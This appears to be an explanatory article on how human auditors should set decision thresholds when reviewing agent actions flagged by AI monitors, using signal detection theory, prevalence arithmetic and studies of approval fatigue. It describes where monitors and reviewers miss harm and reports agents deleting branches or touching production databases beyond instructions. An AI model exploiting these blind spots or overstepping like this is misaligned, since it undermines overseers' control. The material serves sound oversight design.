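# Decision thresholds and prevalence effects in human review of flags from AI monitors

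## What an auditor of AI flags has to decide

In human review of AI monitor flags, a person checks the AI agent actions that an automated monitor has marked as suspicious. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files or send data as well as produce text. Agents mostly do what their users want, but the monitor is there to catch the occasional action that goes wrong, such as deleting the wrong directory or copying a password to a public site.

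Harmful actions are so rare that most of what a monitor flags is harmless. The reviewer looks for a few real cases among many false alarms, already knowing that a machine has flagged each one. Airport baggage screeners and radiologists work under similar conditions, and psychologists have measured their errors for decades. Researchers in AI control, which studies safeguards for AI systems that may not be trustworthy, treat human audits as a limited resource.

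### From action to verdict

An agent action is one step that an agent takes or proposes. The monitor reads the action, usually with some of the surrounding session, and scores how suspicious it is. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises a flag, which means it sends the action to a person, the auditor. The auditor either confirms the action as harmful or dismisses it. After a confirmation, the organisation might block the action, stop the agent or open an investigation. After a dismissal, the agent carries on, and usually nobody looks at that action again.

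Reviewing AI flags involves two thresholds. The first is a number in the monitor's settings, which an engineer can quickly change. The second is the amount of evidence the auditor wants before calling an action harmful, which nobody sets directly. The auditor cannot correct the monitor's omissions, because actions that score below the monitor's threshold never reach the auditor.

Some systems hold a flagged action until a person reviews it, while others let it run and queue the record for later review. A reviewer who sees the record later can still stop the agent's next step, but can't undo the leak of a password.

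Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted migrations against a production database. In auto mode, the agent can read and edit files inside the user's project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. A fast first stage decides whether to allow or block each action, and a second stage reasons at length about the ones the first stage blocked. The classifier blocks actions without human review, and the agent then looks for another route. A person gets involved only after three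 blocks in a row or twenty in one session, whereas in the simpler chain every flag goes to a person.

### One million actions

Suppose an organisation's agents take one million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or 9,999. The auditor's queue therefore holds 10,089 flags, of which 90 are for harmful actions.

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are truly harmful. For someone reading the raw stream of actions it would be 0.01%. For the auditor it is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.89%, and because the auditor sees only flags, this figure is also the flag precision: the share of flags that are truly harmful. In general, with prevalence p in the raw stream, and with H and F for the shares of harmful and of harmless actions that the monitor flags,

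precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

The monitor makes harmful actions about 89 times as common in the auditor's queue as in the stream, but the queue still has 111 harmless flags for every harmful one. At two minutes a flag, one person would need about 42 eight-hour days to review it. The ten harmful actions that the monitor missed are among 989,911 unflagged ones, roughly one in 99,000, so reading unflagged actions at random would be a nearly hopeless way to find them.

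Each verdict on a flag has one of four outcomes. Take an auditor who confirms 72 of the 90 harmful flags and 500 of the 9,999 harmless ones:

| | Auditor confirms | Auditor dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful flag (90) | 72 hits | 18 misses |
| Harmless flag (9,999) | 500 false alarms | 9,499 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the auditor calls harmful, here 72 out of 90, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the auditor calls harmful, here 500 out of 9,999, or 5%. People often mistake the false-alarm rate for the share of confirmed flags that are wrong. That share is 87% here, because 500 of the 572 flags this auditor confirms are harmless. The monitor and auditor together catch 72 of the 100 harmful actions; the monitor missed 10 and the auditor missed 18.

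### Two overlapping curves

A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since an auditor who confirms every flag has a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and perception in the 1950s, is the standard way to measure separately how well an auditor can tell harmful items from harmless ones and how willing the auditor is to call an item "harmful".

A simple model places each flag on a horizontal line according to how harmful it looks to the auditor, with the most harmful-looking flags on the right. In this model, harmless flags form a bell curve, and harmful flags form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmful actions look routine and some harmless ones look alarming. The auditor picks a cut-off on the line and confirms every flag to the right of it. The hit rate is the share of harmful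 flags beyond the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless flags beyond it.

Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two peaks, measured in units of a curve's width (standard deviation). At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the auditor is guessing. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The auditor is reluctant to call things harmful when c is positive and ready to do so when it is negative.

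Both come out of the two rates. Let z(x) be the point on a standard bell curve with the proportion x below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Put the harmless peak at 0, the harmful peak at d' and the cut-off at k. The share of the harmless curve above k is F, which gives z(F) = −k. The share of the harmful curve above k is H, which gives z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k, and measuring k from the midpoint d'/2 gives c:

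d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the auditor above, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d' is 2.49 and c is 0.40. A colleague with the same d' but a c of 1.0 would have a hit rate of about 60% and a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. The colleague would confirm about 54 of the 90 harmful flags and make about 125 false alarms, compared with the first auditor's 500. The two are equally good at telling harmful flags from harmless ones, but the colleague requires more evidence before confirming a flag. Which threshold is better depends on how serious each kind of error is and how rare harm is.

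Harmful actions vary a great deal, so their curve may well be wider than the harmless one, in which case the simple formulas don't fully separate the two quantities. An auditor who sees only ten harmful flags and catches all ten has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so small samples need a correction. H is also hard to measure in practice, because it depends on how many of the dismissed flags were harmful, and an organisation usually doesn't know that unless it has inserted cases with known answers.

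The same arithmetic works for the monitor. A hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% give d' = 3.61 and c = 0.52. Those rates are invented, but Anthropic's tests of its two-stage classifier gave similar results. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and let through 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. Those rates also give a d' of about 3.6, with a stricter criterion of 0.85. Because the sample of 52 cases is small, the true d' could plausibly lie anywhere from about 3.2 to 4.0. Applied to the million actions, Anthropic's rates would produce roughly 4,080 flags, less than half as many as the invented rates would, but with a precision of only 2%.

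### Human approval in 2026

Agents already commonly ask a person before acting. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026 ask for human approval while the agent is running. All 21 give people some part in security, even if only to set which folders or services the agent may access. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications. They also say it is limited by how fast people decide and by automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to overlook what it did not flag.

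The people who answer these prompts are developers with their own work to finish, and fixed rules, rather than a monitor's score, usually determine which actions they have to approve. So they are not quite auditors, but they do judge agent actions one at a time, nearly all of those actions are harmless, and we now have a fair amount of data on how well they do.

The best-known figure is the approval rate. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a flawless reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. In the million-action example, a flawless auditor dismisses 99.1% of the flags. Testing whether reviewers read the requests requires inserting some that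 should be refused.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, a hit rate of 13.6%, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, an early sign of fatigue from long review sessions.

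One reason to discount the 13.6% is that Anthropic published it in support of a product change. Another is that the testers worked in a test environment where a wrong answer could not hurt anything of theirs, and someone guarding a live database would presumably do better. Because the figure is only a hit rate, it also doesn't show whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or needed an extraordinary amount of it before they would object. As a very rough guess, using the 3% of prompts that ordinary Claude Code users reject as the testers' false-alarm rate gives a d' of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5, which means poor discrimination and great reluctance to object. Approving prompts without reading them would produce that pattern, since an unread prompt supplies no evidence.

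A simulation with different materials gave better results, but not reassuring ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent that took seven actions beyond what it should have done. Depending on the condition, people approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, which means hit rates between 33% and 60%. The approval rate was highest among participants who had written their own rules in advance about what to allow, block or ask about. Participants who decided on every action saw eighteen, so more than a third of the actions they judged were overreaching. Harmful actions make up a far smaller share of any real queue, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

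Developers describe the strain of reviewing permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey in which 107 others answered the questions on permissions. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the last figure is probably too low because people were reporting on themselves. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

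Vendors have started to respond by removing people from routine decisions. Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, but it still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent is changing high-stakes production systems. If more vendors do this, more of human review will consist of judging what a monitor has already flagged.

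### Borrowing from screening

Direct experiments on auditors of agent flags are scarce, which is the main reason to look at airport security and radiology. In all three tasks, a person reviews a long series of items, few of which contain the target. Software may already have marked some of them, a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm, and the person seldom learns which dismissals were wrong. Hit rates, false-alarm rates, d' and c are defined the same way for a suitcase, a mammogram or a shell command, so results from one field can at least be expressed in the terms of another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly draws on older automation research to argue that operators lose skill and awareness as a system needs them less, and that overseers of agents are headed for the same loss. It is a position paper, and its evidence on agents specifically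 is still early.

The main difference is that screeners search images, while auditors read records of actions. A knife in a bag appears somewhere in the X-ray, even if at an awkward angle, but the text record of an agent's action may not show the harm at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough (some reports count under both). Approval prompts show a command but not its effects. For instance, an agent might ask to run an ordinary build command on a project with a malicious component, and the build would then read the user's private login key without the prompt mentioning it. For an auditor with only that record, the curves for harmful and harmless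 actions overlap almost completely. A better record could help with this, but making the criterion stricter or more lenient can't help much.

Whether a recorded action is harmful also depends on what the user wanted. Deleting a branch, for example, is routine if the user asked for it and destructive if not. Anthropic found that in most of its classifier's misses, the classifier had recognised the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The evidence about consent is elsewhere in the session, perhaps many steps back. Unlike a baggage screener, who has a few seconds to judge one image, an auditor looking for that evidence has to read through what Mitchell and colleagues describe as a dense and fast-growing mass of reasoning traces, tool calls, plans and messages between components.

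So findings about the decision itself, such as how rarity shifts a person's criterion, should carry over to auditors more safely than findings about where people look. Findings about where people look may still be somewhat relevant, because screeners miss things partly by stopping their search too soon, and readers can do the same. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they skim permission requests, and a quarter said they focus on the command or the title.

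## Where the auditor's threshold should sit

Because the curves for harmful and harmless flags overlap, an auditor can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes the same problem in homeland security. The scores that algorithms give to dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithms are, so someone must choose a cut-off.

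### Deriving the rule

Suppose the auditor has read a flag and come away with some evidence, x. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm (an investigator's time, perhaps, and a user's interrupted work) and C_M the cost of a miss. The auditor should confirm when dismissing has the higher expected cost:

P(harmful | x) × C_M > P(harmless | x) × C_FA.

Before reading, the odds that a flag is harmful are p/(1 − p), where p is the flag precision. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often evidence like x turns up among harmful flags than among harmless ones. Substituting and rearranging, the auditor should confirm when

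likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [C_FA/C_M].

The right-hand side is called beta (β). *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces the formula to 1954 work on signal detection. It points out that nobody has to assign a separate value to each of the two errors, since only the ratio of the values matters.

To turn β into a criterion, put zero at the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that the harmless peak is at −d'/2 and the harmful peak at +d'/2. The height of each curve at x is proportional to exp(−½ × distance from its peak squared). Taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of the heights gives

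ln(likelihood ratio) = ½(x + d'/2)² − ½(x − d'/2)² = d'x.

The cut-off is the point where the likelihood ratio equals β, which gives the form that Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, also use:

c = ln(β)/d'.

Because β is a product, its logarithm is a sum, so the rarity of targets and the seriousness of errors each shift the criterion by their own amount. The auditor is in the same position as the baggage screeners and radiologists Landy describes in *Signal Detection Theory*. Their targets are rare, which calls for a strict criterion, but a miss can be disastrous, which calls for a lenient one.

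### The example queue

Of the 10,089 flags in the queue, 90 are harmful, so the odds against harm are 111 to 1. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks, so this rate is not unusually low for screening. Suppose the auditor has a d' of 2, somewhat worse than the 2.49 in the earlier example.

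If both errors are equally bad, β is 111, its logarithm is 4.71 and c is about 2.36. An auditor who follows the rule perfectly catches about 9% of the harmful flags, or 8 of the 90, dismisses the other 82 and makes about four false alarms. Dismissing those 82 is right under this assumption, because catching many more would mean investigating hundreds of harmless flags.

The two errors are unlikely to be equally bad, though. A false alarm might take half an hour of someone's time, while a miss might expose a customer database. If a miss is 111 times as bad as a false alarm, the two terms cancel and c is 0. The auditor then catches 84% of the harmful flags and confirms 16% of the harmless ones. If a miss is 500 times as bad, c is about −0.75, and the auditor catches 96% of the harmful flags but confirms 40% of the harmless ones, which is about 4,000 false alarms.

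Equivalently, the auditor should confirm any flag whose chance of being harmful exceeds 1/(1 + C_M/C_FA). This threshold is one in two when C_M and C_FA are equal, one in 112 when C_M/C_FA is 111, and one in 501 when it is 500. It applies to the least suspicious flag the auditor should still confirm. At a ratio of 111, the auditor makes about 21 false alarms per hit on average, rather than 111, because most confirmed flags look much more suspicious than the borderline one.

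With d' at 2, a tenfold change in either the cost ratio or the odds moves c by 1.15. With d' at 1, the same change moves c by 2.3, because weaker evidence does less to change what the auditor believed beforehand. The 9% figure is a rough estimate, because a criterion of 2.36 depends on the tails of the curves, where real evidence is least likely to follow a normal distribution.

### Caps and budgets

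A threshold that confirms 4,000 harmless flags may be correct in theory but require more investigations than the organisation can carry out. If it can investigate only about 500 flags from this queue, the auditor should pass on the 500 that look most harmful, which puts c near 0.7. About 56 of those 500 are truly harmful, which is 62% of the 90 harmful flags in the queue.

This limit puts the criterion at 0.7, which minimises cost when a miss costs about 27 times as much as a false alarm. An organisation that believes the true ratio is 111 is therefore investigating too little. The 501st flag, the next in line, has roughly a one in 28 chance of being harmful. A manager deciding whether to pay for more investigators can weigh that chance against the cost of an investigation.

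Another approach is to cap the false-alarm rate and maximize the hit rate under that cap. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson rule, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved that a cut-off on the likelihood ratio achieves this for any cap. Swets and colleagues think the rule suits cases where people can name the highest false-alarm rate they would tolerate, such as 10%. With a cap of 5%, c is 0.64.

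| How the auditor's threshold is set | c | Harmful flags caught (of 90) | False alarms (of 9,999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise cost, errors cost the same | 2.36 | 8 | 4 |
| Minimise cost, a miss costs 111 times as much | 0 | 76 | 1,586 |
| Minimise cost, a miss costs 500 times as much | −0.75 | 86 | about 4,020 |
| Cap false alarms at 5% | 0.64 | 57 | 500 |
| Investigate the top 500 flags | 0.70 | 56 | 444 |

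The cap and the budget give almost identical results here, but their results differ when the queue changes. If the number of flags doubles and precision stays the same, an auditor working to a 5% cap still catches 64% of the harmful ones and produces twice as many false alarms. An auditor limited to 500 investigations has to raise c to about 1.04, and the hit rate falls from 62% to 48%, though no one chose to lower it. In a quiet week, the same budget leads the auditor to investigate flags that are hardly worth investigating. The cost rule avoids both problems but, unlike the other two, requires an estimate of precision and a cost ratio.

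A sensible approach is probably to work out the threshold that minimises expected loss first, then apply the budget as a constraint. The gap between that threshold and the one the budget allows shows how much harm the organisation is accepting for lack of staff. Better evidence also reduces that harm. If a fuller record of the agent's session raised d' from 2 to 3, the same 500 investigations would catch about 90% of the harmful flags.

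### When reading a flag is worth the time

All of this assumes that somebody reads every flag, which is itself a cost. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when checking pays at all, for a person looking over a draft written by AI. Say a draft contains an error with probability q, an error takes κ minutes to find on average, fixing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs C minutes later on. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and each find saves C − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only when

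q > κ/(C − R).

If checking for an error takes five minutes, fixing one takes ten minutes, and missing one wastes ten hours, the break-even error rate is about 0.85%. Below that rate, checking takes more time on average than it saves.

Flag precision can replace q in the formula. If an auditor takes two minutes on average to find the harm in a harmful flag, then at a precision of 0.89%, reading flags is worthwhile if a miss is worse than a hit by the equivalent of at least 224 minutes of work. Most organisations would consider a serious agent failure much worse than losing four hours of work. For the unflagged actions, of which about one in 99,000 is harmful, the same calculation gives 3,300 hours. The real break-even points are higher because the formula leaves out false alarms.

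Some types of flag may fall below the break-even rate, and an organisation might want to stop reading them. Lijo also gives the number of careful checks needed to establish this with 95% confidence, which is about 3 divided by the break-even rate, provided the checks find no errors. At a break-even rate of 0.85%, that is 352 checks. To show that one type of flag is harmful less than 0.1% of the time, auditors would have to read about 3,000 of them properly and find no harmful ones.

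The calculation depends on an accurate error rate. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer whose prompt spelled out the costs. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing in 96% of cases, and it switched between the two close to the break-even point. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error but the true rate was 30%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. An AI model doing the arithmetic in its prompt is no guide to how people behave. But an organisation that gives its auditors a precision figure invites them to do the same arithmetic, so it should keep the figure up to date.

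### The trouble with "be accurate"

Asking auditors to be as accurate as possible, which a manager may do to avoid discussing cost ratios, is harmful in this queue. Maximising the share of correct verdicts treats both errors as equally bad, which leads to the criterion of 2.36 and a hit rate of 9%.

An auditor who dismisses every flag unread is right 99.11% of the time. An ideal accuracy-maximiser, who reads all 10,089 flags carefully, is right 99.15% of the time. An auditor with a criterion of 0 is right only 84% of the time but catches 76 harmful actions, compared with the accuracy-maximiser's 8. If a miss is 111 times as bad as a false alarm, the accuracy-maximiser's errors are nearly three times as bad in total as those of the auditor with a criterion of 0. Ranking auditors by percentage correct would therefore put these three in nearly the reverse of the right order.

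Even a highly skilled auditor, with a d' of 3, would miss more than half of the harmful flags if instructed to maximise accuracy. An auditor with a d' of 1 would catch about one in 78,000, which amounts to dismissing everything.

People also seem to favour accuracy even when their instructions prioritise something else. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, had students act as a security patrol and pick out "suspicious" people whose pictures they had studied earlier. In some blocks, the instructions said it was very important not to miss anyone suspicious and that stopping an innocent person was only a minor inconvenience. The pictures were so alike that the students could barely tell studied ones from new ones (d' was about 0.13). The obvious course was to call nearly everyone suspicious, but the students still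 missed 31% of the suspicious people.

Another group got feedback after every answer, including a red warning after each miss, and missed about ten percentage points more. Kantner and colleagues think the feedback taught these students that only 30% of the people were suspicious, and that they then guessed "innocent" to be right more often. In a second experiment, where half of the people were suspicious, feedback no longer had this effect. Suspicious cases make up far less than 30% of an auditor's queue, so feedback that only marks verdicts right or wrong could well make auditors more reluctant to confirm flags. With an instruction such as "confirm anything with more than a one in a hundred chance of being harmful", auditors would at least be trying to apply the right threshold rather than to get the most verdicts right.

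### Why people adjust too little

Even people who know the odds and the stakes tend to move their criterion less than the rule requires. Psychologists call this conservatism, or "sluggish beta". People adjust too little for both rarity and the stakes, but in recent experiments the shortfall was much larger for the stakes.

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots. Some cues indicated that one side was three times as likely to be correct, and others that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. The ideal shift is the same in both cases. The likelihood cues moved the median criterion by 0.55 to 0.75, where the ideal was 0.76 to 0.95. The points cues moved it by only 0.19 to 0.30, where the ideal was 0.67 to 0.74. However, the likelihood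 cues were right on 66% of trials, not the 75% that participants had been led to expect, and participants' response to these cues did not fall short of the ideal shift for the true odds.

Setting a threshold on a machine, as an engineer might for a monitor, is no easier. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold of a warning system for faulty products. Depending on the batch, a miss was penalised 2.4 times as heavily as a false alarm, or the other way round. Switching between the two should have moved the threshold by about 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, but the students moved it by less than 0.5. One group could see the chance that a product was faulty given a warning, the equivalent of flag precision. That group adjusted almost perfectly to how common faults were but still nearly ignored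 the penalties. Its settings fitted a rule of maximising accuracy better than any other rule the study tested.

This combination is bad for an auditor, because rarity raises the criterion and costs should lower it again. As a crude extrapolation, suppose an auditor makes three-quarters of the ideal adjustment for rarity and a third of the ideal adjustment for costs, roughly as in the dots experiment. In the example queue, with a cost ratio of 111, this auditor's c would be about 1.0 instead of the ideal 0, and they would catch half of the harmful flags instead of 84%. Nobody has shown that those fractions hold at odds of 111 to 1, so the size of the shortfall is a guess. I still expect the criterion to be too high, since auditors usually see every day how rare harm is and seldom see the consequences of a miss.

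Researchers disagree about the cause. People may misjudge the odds, misunderstand how the evidence is distributed, or match their answers to the frequencies, confirming about as many flags as they think are harmful. Kantner and colleagues favour an older suggestion by the psychologists David Green and John Swets, that people are reluctant to give the same answer nearly every time when they are supposed to be looking at the evidence. Financial incentives didn't overcome this in the patrol experiments, where students without feedback still missed nearly 30% when a miss cost 20 cents and a false alarm cost nothing.

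Some evidence suggests that people do better when they set the threshold explicitly. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, observers were less conservative when they placed a threshold directly than when they chose between two answers case by case. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that larger rewards for rarer targets reduced misses and weakened the effect of rarity. People can therefore take the consequences of errors into account, but an organisation shouldn't rely on a briefing about those consequences to get them to set the right threshold.

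It might be better for auditors to rate only how strong the evidence of harm is, and for the organisation to decide, from precision and costs, which ratings lead to an investigation. Zheng and colleagues also found that participants discriminated somewhat less well when they had to hold a shifted criterion, so asking auditors to maintain an extreme one may reduce their sensitivity.

### Unknown costs and disputed harms

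One might object that the formula requires precise values that nobody knows. No one can say how much harm a missed agent action will do, since most do little and a few might be catastrophic. Auditors also disagree about which actions count as risky, and later studies of agent review have measured how much.

Anyone who confirms some flags and dismisses others is acting on an implied cost ratio, even if they never name one. The implied ratio of a miss to a false alarm is (1 − p)/p divided by exp(c × d'). The auditor from the earlier example, with a d' of 2.49 and a c of 0.40, behaves as if a miss were about 41 times as bad as a false alarm. The stricter colleague, with a c of 1.0, behaves as if it were about 9 times as bad. A manager who doesn't know the true ratio may still be able to say that 9 is too low.

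People who aren't given a threshold choose their own. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which technicians at 17 bases inspected 149 metal specimens for cracks. Ultrasound was used by 121 technicians and electrical currents by 133. Their false-alarm rates ran from zero to nearly 100%. The technicians also differed in skill, but with a spread that wide, whether an aircraft was grounded depended heavily on who inspected it.

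Thresholds can also become outdated when prevalence changes. Swets and colleagues found that manufacturers set the cut-offs of early HIV tests for screening donated blood, and that the cut-offs stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Infection rates in the groups tested ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. With the relative harm of misses and false alarms held constant, the ideal β would have fallen from about 3,000 in the lowest-rate group to nearly 1 in the highest. An auditing team could make the same mistake if it kept judging flags by the same threshold after a change to the monitor altered their precision.

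A rough range for the cost ratio is often enough to set a good threshold. If the organisation believes that a miss costs between 30 and 300 times as much as a false alarm, the ideal c lies between 0.65 and −0.50, and the hit rate between 64% and 93%. If it settles on a ratio of 100, the total cost of errors is about 31% above the minimum if the true ratio is 30, and about 25% above it if the true ratio is 300. Maximising accuracy, which treats the ratio as 1, would put the total 67% above the minimum in the first case and at five times the minimum in the second.

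The range can also differ by type of action. Deleting files in a scratch folder might deserve a ratio of 10, while sending customer data to an outside server might deserve 1,000. If the two types had the same precision, the ideal criteria would be about 1.2 and −1.1. Using one threshold for both would waste investigations on file deletions and let data leaks through.

If missing a catastrophic action could be a million times as harmful as a false alarm, an auditor who follows this rule will confirm practically every flag, and the review becomes a formality. It is probably better to block such actions by default, so that the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's threshold.

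Disagreement about what is harmful is a separate problem, because it concerns which curve a flag belongs to, and no cost ratio can settle that. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, by Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, describes a similar problem in air traffic control. The rules define a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. But a controller may treat a gap of 8 miles as urgent in busy airspace and not worry much about a gap of 6 miles in level cruise. The paper proposes scoring both events and responses by degree, from 0 to 1, rather than as yes or no.

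Auditors could also use graded verdicts. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker can set two or three thresholds at once, each leading to a different action. Law schools, for example, presume to admit applicants above one score, presume to reject those below another, and read the files in between more closely. Air traffic controllers do this informally. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) examines cases in which controllers responded to an alert but held off acting until they knew more.

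For an auditor, the middle verdict would be "hold for more evidence", such as a request for the rest of the session or a question to the user. Suppose such a check is a tenth as bad as a false alarm and always establishes whether the flagged action is harmful. At a cost ratio of 111, the check is then worth making whenever the chance of harm is between about one in 1,100 and nine in ten. Real checks are less conclusive, and holding is low-risk only if the agent's action is paused in the meantime, but the range is wide enough that holding would still be worthwhile for many flags even if checks were much less conclusive and delay carried some risk.

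Written definitions deal with the remaining disagreement. An auditing team might define an action as harmful if the user did not authorise it and it either can't be undone or reaches outside the project. Examples help make the wording more precise. In the mammography research that Swets and colleagues describe, specialists agreed on names for the features of an image and chose sample images to mark points on each rating scale. General radiologists who then used the checklist, along with a computer's estimate of the chance of cancer, found 80% of cancers, up from 67%, at the same false-alarm rate of 20%. Because they used both aids together, it is unclear how much the shared definitions contributed. An auditing team could build its own scale from old flags with known outcomes, with two or three examples for each grade, and revise the wording whenever two auditors grade the same record differently.

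## How the monitor's threshold changes the auditor's task

In the example, an engineer set the monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless actions. That choice produced a queue of 10,089 flags, with odds of 111 to 1 against any given flagged action being harmful. A different threshold would change both the length of the auditor's queue and how strongly a flag indicates harm.

### Two detectors in series

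Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the same arrangement in automated factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where a machine raises an alarm and an operator checks the data before confirming or rejecting it. They modelled the machine and the operator as two detectors, each watching a noisy channel. Designers usually pick the threshold that gives the machine the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the machine and operator together, and that designers could gain a lot by accounting for the operator's workload when they set it.

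If the auditor sees only flags, the organisation catches a harmful action only when both detectors catch it. The end-to-end hit rate is therefore a product:

end-to-end hit rate = monitor's hit rate × auditor's hit rate on flags.

In the opening example, the combined hit rate was 90% × 80%, or 72%. False-alarm rates multiply in the same way. An auditor in this position can only remove flags. Compared with acting on every flag automatically, adding an auditor therefore always loses some hits, unless the auditor is perfect, and the only benefit is fewer false alarms.

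The example monitor has a d' of about 3.6. Its threshold can sit anywhere along the curve that this d' allows:

| Monitor's false-alarm rate | Monitor's hit rate | Flags per million actions | Flag precision | Eight-hour days to read them, at two minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | about 50,100 | 0.19% | 209 |
| 1% | 90% | 10,089 | 0.89% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 1,070 | 6.5% | 4.5 |

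Loosening the monitor from 0.1% to 5% sends the auditor about 28 more harmful actions and 49,000 more harmless ones. The organisation catches more harm at 5% only if the auditor keeps more than about 72% of the hit rate they had at 0.1% (70 / 97.5 ≈ 0.72). An auditor who catches 95% of the harmful flags in the short queue would have to catch more than about 68% of them in the long one. Moving from 0.1% to 1% adds fewer flags, but the auditor has to keep slightly more of their hit rate, about 78%.

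### Axelsson's base-rate argument

This problem arose in computer security long before AI agents. An intrusion detection system checks a network or computer for signs of attack and alerts a security officer. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small site with a few dozen users, whose machines together write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, and grouped the records into 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions.

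Suppose the detector catches both of the day's intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it also raises one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which still sounds low, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. The hit rate affects precision, the share of alarms that are real, much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduces precision only from two-thirds to about 58%.

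The odds that a flag is real equal the odds of harm in the stream multiplied by H/F, where H is the monitor's hit rate and F is its false-alarm rate. H can't rise above 1, so once a monitor catches most harm, the only way to make its flags much more trustworthy is to reduce F. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise attacks, limits what a detector can do. Several of the detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Two decades later, *Cry Wolf* (2020) reported that often more than 95% of the alarms from such systems were still false.

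The arithmetic is sound, but Axelsson's target for precision also depends on the claim that officers would soon ignore a system whose alarms are mostly false. Axelsson took this claim from studies of plant control and said that nobody had tested it in intrusion detection. Testing it would take experiments on trust. Without the claim, high precision has no special value. For two-thirds of the example monitor's flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 70,000, and it would then catch only 28 of the 100 harmful actions. That would be a bad choice for an organisation that considers a miss 111 times as bad as a false alarm.

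Precision also depends on what people count as harmful. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) scored one set of alarms from an intrusion detector called MAGIC against two published sets of labels for the same data. Precision was 94.4% with one set of labels and below 0.1% with the other. Much of the gap arose because the label sets differ in how many events are labeled as part of an attack. For a comparison of precision before and after a threshold change to be meaningful, an auditing team has to use the same definition of harm for both measurements.

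### One criterion for flags, another for everything else

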